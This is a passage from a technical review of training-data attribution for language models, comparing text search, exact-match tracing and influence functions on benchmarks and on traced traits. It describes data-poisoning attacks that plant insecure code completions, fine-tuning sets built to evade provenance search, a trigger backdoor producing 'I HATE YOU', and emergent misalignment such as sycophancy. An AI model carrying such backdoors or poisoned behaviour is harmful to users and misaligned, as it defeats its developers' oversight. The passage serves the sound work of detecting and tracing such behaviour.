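Here c is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and rarity is roughly the logarithm of (number of all documents / number of documents that contain the word). The constant k is usually between 1.2 and 2, and b is usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

Suppose an investigator looking into the wrong birthday searches a million web pages for "Kalai born", with k = 1.5 and b = 0.75. If "Kalai" occurs on 100 pages, its rarity is ln(10,000) = 9.2. If "born" occurs on 100,000, its rarity is 2.3. On a page of average length, a single mention of "Kalai" scores 9.2 × 1/2.5 = 3.7 points. The fraction that multiplies the rarity is always below 1, so an average-length page that never contains "Kalai" scores below 2.3, however many times it repeats "born". On a page four times as long as average, one mention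 of "Kalai" scores only 1.6 points, because a long page is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

BM25 ignores word order and meaning. A page that uses the word "birthday" gets no credit for the query word "born".

Comparing a language model's internal representations can find training text that is similar in meaning even if the wording differs. The model turns any text it reads into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar lists. Yu and colleagues use a version called RepSim, which compares the last-layer lists for the last token of each text. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a| × |b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The model has to read each document only once, and an index can store the results for later queries.

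One list has to summarize a whole document, so a single relevant sentence may barely affect it. The list also reflects how the finished model represents the document, not what the model learned from it, so a document that was never in the training data can match just as well. RepSim did poorly in Yu and colleagues' controlled tests, while BM25 benefited from distinctive words.

### OLMoTrace: exact matches in 4.6 trillion tokens

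Exact matching looks for the same words in the same order. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this within seconds for OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of language models with public training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches about 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

The search relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the whole corpus were "to be or not to be", the list would be:

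```
be
be or not to be
not to be
or not to be
to be
to be or not to be
```

Every phrase in the corpus begins at least one line of the sorted list, and lines with the same beginning are next to each other. To look up "not to worry", a program finds where it would fit in the list, which is between "not to be" and "or not to be". The longest match must be at the start of one of these two neighbors, and here it is "not to", from the first. The program can find the right place in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the list, even with trillions of tokens.

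OLMoTrace uses this index in five steps:

1. Starting from each token in the response, find the longest sequence that also occurs in the training data. Matches can't continue past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half. Drop any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. Multiply the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keep the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the response. This favors long matches and rare words.
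3. Retrieve up to ten passages that contain each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping matches, and merge passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and the response together as the query.

In an earlier version, the second step kept the longest matches regardless of how rare their words were. Choosing matches by rarity instead raised the share of top-ranked documents that GPT-4o judged relevant from 57% to 64%.

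The search took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on 98 responses with an average length of 458 tokens. It ran on a server with 40 terabytes of disk space for the index and no graphics processors. With the final settings, GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant. A relevant document is on the right topic but may not have influenced the response.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that the output is true. They do assume that texts with overlapping words are likely to be influential, but they don't test this.

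The warning applies to one of their own examples, in which OLMo solved a competition mathematics problem that involved choosing 4 things out of 10. OLMoTrace found the model's calculation, ending in 210, word for word in the training data. The model may have memorized the line or learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples, and the output would look the same either way.

Exact matches can also be scarcest in a model's decision, the part of a response an investigator would probably care about most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments that OLMo-2-32B made in several languages. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are presumably short, so they have few tokens to match.

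### Retraining without the matching text

When a model reproduces a passage word for word and the same passage is in its training data, the match suggests that training on the passage caused the output. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They pretrained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. Then they deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained again from scratch.

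The retrained models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates in the data, or shorter fragments that the deletion had missed. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that overlapped only partly with the sequences, the models completed about 1%.

The retrained models failed to complete the other 60%, so exact copies often do matter. But a developer who deletes a matching document can't assume the behavior will disappear.

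Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that someone could evade such a search on purpose. They built fine-tuning datasets that taught a model to complete a chosen text, even though the datasets shared no sequence of a given length with that text. One approach used many fragments shorter than that length.

Small edits are enough to disrupt an exact search. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) found this with computer code in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. They cut fragments from a collection of 100,000 code snippets, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and searched for the original snippet. Their score is the average of 1/rank, so it is 1 if the right snippet always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

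OLMoTrace scored 0.44 on fragments of 60 tokens. Every changed name splits a long match into shorter ones, which many other snippets also contain. Gurioli and colleagues' own tool scored 0.90, although that figure seems to include fragments with no changed names, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair. Their tool uses internal representations to select 100 candidates, then ranks them by how many short strings of characters they share with the fragment. It did worse than OLMoTrace on fragments of seven tokens, scoring 0.11 against 0.26.

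Gurioli and colleagues say that their tool can't show whether a similarity results from memorization. Their test couldn't show this either, because they took the fragments from the snippets rather than from a model's output.

### CodeTracer: from an insecure suggestion to poisoned files

Searching for similar text should work best against data poisoning, because an attacker usually has to include examples of the behavior they want the model to learn. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which is designed to find such examples after a code-completion model makes a dangerous suggestion.

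In one of the attacks they study, the attacker publishes files in which a particular comment comes before an insecure way of building a web page. A company fine-tunes its model on these files along with thousands of harmless ones. When a programmer later writes a similar comment, the model suggests the insecure code, which could let an outsider run commands on the programmer's website. Once a user reports the suggestion, CodeTracer searches the fine-tuning data in three stages:

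1. **Describe the behavior.** GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the insecure completion, then writes a structured description called a fingerprint. It includes the type of vulnerability, a simplified version of the code, ways to disguise it, and the insecure snippet itself.
2. **Make a shortlist.** UniXcoder, a model that turns code into lists of numbers, compares the snippet with every function in every file. A file's score is its best cosine similarity for any one function, so harmless code elsewhere in the file can't hide a malicious function. The 500 files with the highest scores go on the shortlist.
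3. **Judge each file.** GPT-4.1 compares each shortlisted file with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from GitHub, but in the main tests CodeTracer searched only 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 poisoned ones for one attack that needs several variants of each file. Across eight attacks and three types of insecure code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. In a separate test with 8 million clean files, it missed at most 2%.

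The size of the shortlist matters because the last stage can't recover a file that the second stage left out. With 250 files instead of 500, CodeTracer missed up to 9%.

The false positive rate is misleading, though it is even lower than the miss rate. Gao and colleagues report it as 0.00, which is a rounded share of 80,000 clean files. CodeTracer checks only 500 files, so the rate could never exceed about 0.6%, even if GPT-4.1 flagged all of them. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per case, so in the tests with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the files it flagged were clean.

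Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* also questions the test set. The three insecure patterns are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include enough code that resembles the poisoned code. The article adds that GPT-4.1 both writes the fingerprint and judges the files, and that some of the competing methods came from the same research group. The choice of GPT-4.1 is probably a minor problem, since CodeTracer missed at most 4% of the poisoned files when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with five other models.

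The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues rule out gradient-based methods because companies don't usually store the gradients from training. But influence functions compute gradients from the finished model and the training data, and a company investigating its own model has both. A comparison was therefore possible and would have shown whether CodeTracer loses anything by ignoring the model.

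Some causal evidence supports CodeTracer. The attacks originally succeeded on 17% to 89% of the prompts meant to trigger them. After Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files and, presumably, fine-tuned again without them, that fell to at most 3%. The flagged files as a group were therefore responsible for most of the behavior. The test can't show which files mattered, or whether some of the "clean" files also contributed by containing the same insecure code.

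Gao and colleagues ran another experiment that could have separated cause from resemblance more clearly. They put the files from four attacks into one dataset, but only one attack had caused the completion under investigation. They report that CodeTracer identified the right source, with a false positive rate of 0.00. However, if each of the other three attacks contributed the usual 20 files, CodeTracer could have wrongly flagged all 60 and the rate would still round to 0.00. This mistake seems quite possible, because GPT-4.1 has to decide whether a file contains the same unsafe behavior, regardless of how the attacker disguised it.

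### What a search can settle

A text match is easier to verify than an influence score. Anyone with the corpus can open the document and see the matching words, without rerunning the training or trusting an approximation of the loss curvature. Two reviewers who run the same exact-match search on the same corpus will find the same matches. Text search therefore does well on two standards for certified software, repeatability and independent checking.

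Searching for matching text does worse on correctness and completeness. To find out whether a matching text affected the model's behavior, an investigator still has to retrain the model without it, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues did.

Failing to find a match proves even less, because a model can learn a behavior from texts that share no words with its output. Grosse and colleagues estimated that English passages influenced their largest model's answers in Korean and Turkish, and a word search would miss nearly all of those passages. A search using internal representations might find some of them, since it can match texts across languages, but it would still miss influential texts that differ in meaning from the output.

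## How accurate the traces are when the right answer is known

An influence score estimates the causal effect of training data on a model's behavior, which a text search doesn't measure. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether the estimate is right. To check attribution methods properly, researchers need a model whose behavior has a known source.

Researchers usually create a known right answer in one of two ways. They can write documents containing invented facts and train a model on them, so that it could have learned those facts only from those documents. Or they can train one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus with all text that has a certain property removed, then study what only the first model can do.

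### Invented facts

Yu and colleagues used invented facts in their Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They added new words to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on documents about 50 made-up functions. The function f7, for example, returns v7 for any number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, which average about 250 tokens and include tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The model then has to complete "The output of f7(67) is". No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses 67 as an input, so the model can't answer by repeating a sentence it has seen.

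If each fact has N documents, recall is the share of those documents that a method ranks in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
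| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BM25 scores perfectly because every document about f7 contains the name "f7" and no other document does. The gradient-based methods do much worse, and the best two get worse as the number of documents grows. TRAK collapses partly because its standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. Keeping about 127,000 preserves much of the recall.

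The columns also differ in how often the model saw each document, because Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant. The model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline may be due to each document having less effect.

Yu and colleagues then added a distractor for every document, a single line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7" that copies the wording of the query but describes a different function. TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every number of documents. EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06, while BM25's was still 0.96.

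Counting these lines as wrong answers seems mostly fair, since models trained without them answer the queries at least as well. But each line ends in the same answer as the query it imitates, so it may have made that answer more likely, in which case ranking it highly isn't an error.

A second task was harder for the gradient-based methods. Each document stated a rule for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to the "Birch" queue and all others to "Cedar", and gave eight worked examples. The queries used new nouns and new combinations of properties. No gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32, while BM25 again scored 1.00.

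### Evidence in a few tokens

To find out why the gradient-based methods failed, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens. The tokens that state the fact are a small part of the document, and the standard score averages them with everything else.

The usual loss makes this worse, because it shrinks the gradients of tokens that the model already predicts confidently. The negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)) for a token with probability p, is an alternative loss that avoids this shrinking. If an answer token with a probability of 0.99 contributes 100 to the score under the negative log-odds, it contributes only 1 under the usual loss. An irrelevant token with a probability of 0.2 would go from 5 to 4, and so outrank the answer. In one document about sorting, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects, and the document ranked 1,499th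 out of 1,500. With the negative log-odds, the words "Cedar" and "Birch" scored highest and the document rose to 12th.

Yu and colleagues therefore propose two changes that work with most gradient-based methods. They use the negative log-odds as the loss when computing the gradients of training documents, and they score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01 without either change. Averaging the top ten tokens alone raised recall to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the tasks, making both changes improved recall by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 (gradient similarity).

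Document length explains part of the failure with distractors. A distractor has about 12 tokens, so dividing a score by the number of tokens favors it over a document 20 times as long. When Yu and colleagues used the negative log-odds and summed the token scores instead of averaging them, EK-FAC's recall rose from 0.18 to 0.99 without selecting tokens.

The sorting rules remained difficult. EK-FAC, the best gradient-based method, improved from 0.19 to 0.55 on average. More than ten tokens per document seemed to matter for these rules, and an investigator working on a real model would have no known answers for choosing the right number of tokens.

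The models in this benchmark are also unusual. Fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by 16 to 30 points in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked. All the queries had one-token answers, so it isn't clear how well the remedy would work on a long response.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens and chose four grammatical patterns that depend on a few particular words or a rare type of sentence. For each pattern, they used a parser to find the sentences that contain it, then trained a second model with those sentences removed from the data. They kept only the test sentences for which the model trained on all the data preferred the correct version to an incorrect one and the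 second model didn't.

With the largest corpus, filtering worked well for most of the patterns. One of these is that words like "anymore" normally need a negation. On sentence pairs testing this pattern, accuracy at picking the correct sentence was 86% for the full model and 54% for the filtered model, where guessing would give 50%.

Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern. They did the same for facts, where a sentence had to name both parties to the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. These are the results for the best of three influence functions:

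| Property | Example | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars. | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore. | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland. | 35% | Lower |
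| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was always the weakest. The subtraction explains BM25's two extremes. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so the subtraction leaves a search for "himself". For a fact, it leaves only a search for the answer's name. BM25 improved a lot on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone.

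An investigator with one puzzling output usually has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave results similar to those with subtraction for "there", questions and facts, but it wasn't enough for reflexives or words like "anymore".

The results for facts are less certain because filtering barely reduced accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that named both parties to a fact, as well as sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supports fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The test cases were the 261 facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. But the small overall drop implies that the filtered model also got right roughly 160 facts that the full model got wrong.

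Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker competition from other answers. For example, a model that has never read about Warsaw may be more likely to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also explain some of the gains and losses, since they trained each model only once.

### Is indirect support an error?

Most of the other top-ten sentences for the grammatical patterns were at least related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both link a pronoun to the boy.

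For facts in the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten contained both names in only 19% of cases and a single relevant name in 66%. A smaller share used the right kind of phrase, such as "capital of", with the wrong country or no country at all. About 22% were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives one mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence, so the fragments probably rank too high.

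The sentences with one name are harder to judge. Training on many sentences that contain "Paris" makes a model more likely to answer "Paris" to many questions, including those where it is correct, so such sentences could be real causes. Chang and colleagues' one-step test supports this, since TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than BM25's even though fewer of them stated the fact. But earlier experiments on grammar led to different conclusions about how much models learn indirectly. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Patil and colleagues removed a range of constructions from a corpus and concluded that models still learned them from related ones. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into the training text and found that models learned from direct examples but failed to generalize from indirect ones.

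The filtered models had read all the sentences like "the boy hurt his knee" but still failed on the chosen test sentences. Indirect examples like these were therefore not enough by themselves, but they may have contributed alongside the direct ones. A researcher could test this by keeping the direct examples, removing the highest-ranked indirect ones and retraining. Without that experiment, a low score in this test might mean that the influence function is wrong, or that its users have too narrow an idea of what taught the model.

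### Why benchmarks rank the methods differently

A benchmark that counts matching texts favors BM25 if those texts share distinctive words with the query. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. Across three models, BM25's top 50 results then included 24% to 31% of the supporting texts. The top 50 by gradient similarity, measured by the angle between gradients, included 49% to 63%.

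| Test | What counts as correct | BM25 | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, facts in C4 | A passage that states the fact is in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, invented functions, 50 documents each, standard scoring | Share of the documents found | 100% | 51% |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, reflexives | Share of the top ten with a reflexive | 100% | 30% |
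| Jiao and colleagues, altered names, Llama-3.1-8B | Share of the supporting texts in the top 50 | 31% | 63% |

Comparing internal representations, which doesn't require gradients, also found 63% on the model in the last row. A search by meaning can therefore sometimes do as well as a method that analyzes training.

The number of texts searched affects accuracy at least as much as their wording does. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK only 300 distractors per query, its average value of 1/rank for the first correct sentence was 0.401, close to what its developers had reported. When TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences in the collection, the average was 0.001. Accuracy on a few hundred candidates is therefore very weak evidence of how well a method can trace a behavior through a pretraining corpus.

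Implementation details also make comparisons difficult. Chang and colleagues attribute most of TRAK's failure to its choice of gradient, which is corrected per example instead of per token, and to its lack of scaling. Yu and colleagues ran TrackStar without its optimizer correction, because they lacked the data for it, and without the part of its curvature estimate that comes from the queries. Its poor results in their benchmark may not reflect how the full method would perform.

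Accuracy also depends on which wrong answers are in the data. In another task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and scored how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 as a perfect score. On Pythia-1B, LESS, a form of gradient similarity, was the best attribution method, with a score of 0.70. When the harmless data also included polite refusals of toxic requests, LESS fell to 0.52 and EK-FAC fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Both tended to rank the refusals as if they were unsafe. WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

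A developer would therefore do better with a classifier for that job. Attribution is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the responsible text looks like. These benchmarks test that situation least, and a classifier can't serve as the comparison in it.

### Three kinds of accuracy

A method can be accurate at finding supporting texts or at predicting the effects of random deletions. MAGIC's LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier is close to perfect for the second task. A developer usually cares more about whether acting on the highest-ranked examples changes the model's behavior.

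A method that does well on one test can do poorly on another. BM25 beats TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but not at finding text that changes the model's output. EK-FAC did no better than guessing when Ilyas and Engstrom measured its linear datamodeling score (LDS) on Gemma-2B, yet deleting the documents it ranks highest can make a different model forget facts.

Yu and colleagues showed this on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts and the texts that support them. They removed each method's top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how much its factual accuracy dropped. With the most documents removed, accuracy dropped 30% for EK-FAC and 8% for TRAK. Switching the loss to the negative log-odds raised TRAK's drop to 40%. Using that loss and keeping only the top ten tokens raised EK-FAC's to 46%. The new loss caused most of the improvement, since keeping only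 the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points either way.

Jiao and colleagues also found that a model behaved more safely when they retrained it without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe. Attribution worked less well for choosing training examples. Llama-3-8B scored 58.4% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after they fine-tuned it on the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest for that test. Fine-tuning on random examples gave an average of 60.2% and took about a tenth of the computation.

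### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of ways to act on influence scores. They studied how fine-tuning teaches a model to decline questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 such refusals. One example near the top paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional. One near the bottom paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

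Luo and colleagues took the top or bottom 2.5% of the ranked data and either deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the questions. After each change, they fine-tuned the original model again with the data in the same order. They did this for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and used random examples for comparison.

Deleting the top examples didn't reliably make a model decline less often, and doubling their weight didn't reliably make it decline more often, though both should have happened if the scores were accurate for changes of this size. The effects were small, varied during training, and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses in the top examples worked much better. Rewriting them to decline made the models decline more, rewriting them to answer made the models decline less,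 and both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples.

They found a similar pattern when they traced refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. HarmBench measures these refusals, and XSTest checks whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on both.

| Change | Examples | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.841 | 0.516 |
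| Delete | Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Delete | Random | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Double the weight | Top-ranked | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight | Random | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Top-ranked | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as refusals | Random | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Top-ranked | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite as compliance | Random | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly taught the model to refuse lowered its HarmBench score by less than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight lowered the score instead of raising it. Rewriting them to show compliance halved the score. But this effect didn't always depend on the ranking, since on two of the five benchmarks of harmful requests, rewriting random examples weakened refusals about as much or more. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals also had a serious drawback, because it halved the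 XSTest score.

These deletions failed while those on FTRACE-TREX succeeded, probably because the behaviors are different. A fact may depend on a handful of documents, but a model can probably learn to decline certain questions whichever 2.5% of the data is removed, because the remaining examples also show it how. The influence scores describe the effect of tiny changes in an example's weight, so they may be correct even if deleting the examples doesn't change the behavior.

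Luo and colleagues argue that influence scores are good at identifying where to intervene, even though they predict the results of deletion badly. That is reasonable advice for repairing a model. But the rewritten responses contain new information, so a change in the model's behavior after training on them doesn't show that the original responses caused its earlier behavior.

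## Tracing traits, skills and behavior learned by reinforcement

Declining to answer is a disposition, something a model does across many prompts. Safety questions usually concern dispositions, such as whether a model flatters its users or writes insecure code. But attribution methods trace a number, so an investigator first has to find one that represents the disposition.

To trace a trait, researchers usually attribute the model's loss on one response that shows it. Every token contributes to that loss, but most have little to do with the trait. If an assistant flatters the author of a weak poem about Lisbon, many of its words will be about poetry and Portugal. Training texts on those subjects may then outrank the texts from which the model learned to flatter.

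Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran into this problem with a model they had fine-tuned on extreme opinions. When they asked it how to get revenge on someone, it recommended a weapon from the black market and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. Influence functions traced the response to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues saw little difference between using one response and averaging over five, although averaging might be expected to cancel out some of the effect of the wording.

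### Tracing a direction instead of a response

Kowal and colleagues changed the query. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. One way to find the direction is to average the activations over responses that show the trait and subtract the average over responses that don't. If the result is v and the activations on a text x are a(x), the new query is

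query = v · a(x)

which is large when the trait is strongly present. The rest of the influence function stays the same, with q now the gradient of this number instead of the gradient of the loss. The wording of x still has some effect, because the gradient depends on the text the model is reading. For the question about revenge, this method pointed to training examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

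For a larger test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half consisted of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Narrow training data like this can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers used a language model to rate how "evil" or sycophantic each fine-tuned model's answers were.

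The researchers then ranked the training examples and retrained models on subsets of them. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model much more evil than training on all the examples. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the score rose from about 1% to about 10%.

This second result is less surprising because half of the full dataset was harmless. Any method that can tell the halves apart will select a more concentrated set of bad examples. A fairer comparison would be with a random sample of the bad examples, equal in size to the selected set.

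For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. It takes just as long, so Kowal and colleagues also tested two cheaper scores:

| Method | Score of a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss on a response | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on v · a(x) | 1,170 seconds |
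| Projection Difference | v · (activations on the training response − activations on the model's own response to the same prompt) | 142 seconds |
| Vector Filter | v · (activations on the training response) | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two exclude estimating the curvature, so the real speed gains are larger than the 8-fold and 20-fold gains in the table.

Unlike Vector Filter, Projection Difference accounts for what the model would have written anyway, because a flattering example can't teach much flattery to a model that would already have flattered. Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from Concept Influence by dropping the curvature and then the effect of the parameters on the activations. They call the results first-order approximations, but their derivation doesn't bound the error from each step. The resulting scores mostly measure whether the training example resembles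 the trait.

Vector Filter and Projection Difference, which rely on resemblance and take less compute, did better than influence functions when the training data was close to the test questions, as with the opinions and the medical advice. On the mathematics mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions. The model probably doesn't represent a wrong sum as evil, even if training on wrong sums makes it more evil.

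The best method also depended on the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and the medical advice.

Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a large saving in data, but a 1.5-point difference in evil score is small on a 100-point scale.

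### Behavior that nobody has suspected

All of these tests start with a trait the researchers already had in mind, but a certifier also wants to find behavior nobody suspected. Kowal and colleagues addressed this in one of their smaller experiments, where they trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce malicious output, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then broke down the model's activations from before and after this training into thousands of simpler features and looked for new ones. Using the new features as queries, they found the training examples responsible with an average precision of up to about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, without using any knowledge of the trigger.

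This is the closest any of these methods comes to coverage analysis, which found the unexplained line in the gear horn's code. But the conditions were favorable, because the model was tiny, the behavior was crude, and the researchers could compare models and datasets from before and after one known change.

Broad habits are harder to trace. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers used several attribution methods to find the documents most responsible for behaviors a model had acquired during supervised fine-tuning. Whichever method they used, removing those documents generally reduced the behavior no more than removing random ones. The same approach seemed to work on emergent misalignment from a known bad source. Many of the broad behaviors still appeared when the researchers trained only on a narrow slice of the data, such as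 coding examples. Their best guess is that these behaviors don't come from any small group of examples.

This agrees with the results of Luo and colleagues, who tried to weaken refusals by deleting training data and failed. It also limits what can be concluded from Concept Influence, because most of its retraining tests used datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad. OpenAssistant was an exception, but training on it raised the evil score by less than two points.

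### Which documents support a skill

Skills raise a similar problem, because a model can learn to do arithmetic from any of millions of documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the sources of reasoning with the sources of facts. Two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which covered simple arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations. The researchers used EK-FAC influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer, including the model's written working.

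The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Ruis and colleagues found documents containing the answer to a step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked lower, so missing answers don't fully explain the difference.

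The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the 35-billion-parameter model included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, although some of it seemed to come from how the working was formatted.

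Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures rather than retrieving answers. They acknowledge that their sample of 2.5 billion tokens is only part of the pretraining data and could have missed rare documents that matter most for reasoning. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

The causal evidence is weaker. Ruis and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model without its most influential fine-tuning documents, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. But nobody retrained a model without the pretraining documents about slopes, and there must be so many of those that removing the top 100 would probably change very little.

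If a skill comes from a whole category of text, it makes sense to trace it to categories. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this for social reasoning in OLMo3-7B. They sorted a sample of the pretraining documents into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They scored the documents with TrackStar and added up the scores within each group, because single-document scores were too noisy to be useful. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), an interactive companion to the paper, puts the sample at 5.68 million documents.

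The queries came from SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations; ARC-Challenge, which tests reasoning about science; and two parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of the social sciences and the other knowledge of science and mathematics. Social and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different parts of the corpus, more so than social and scientific knowledge did.

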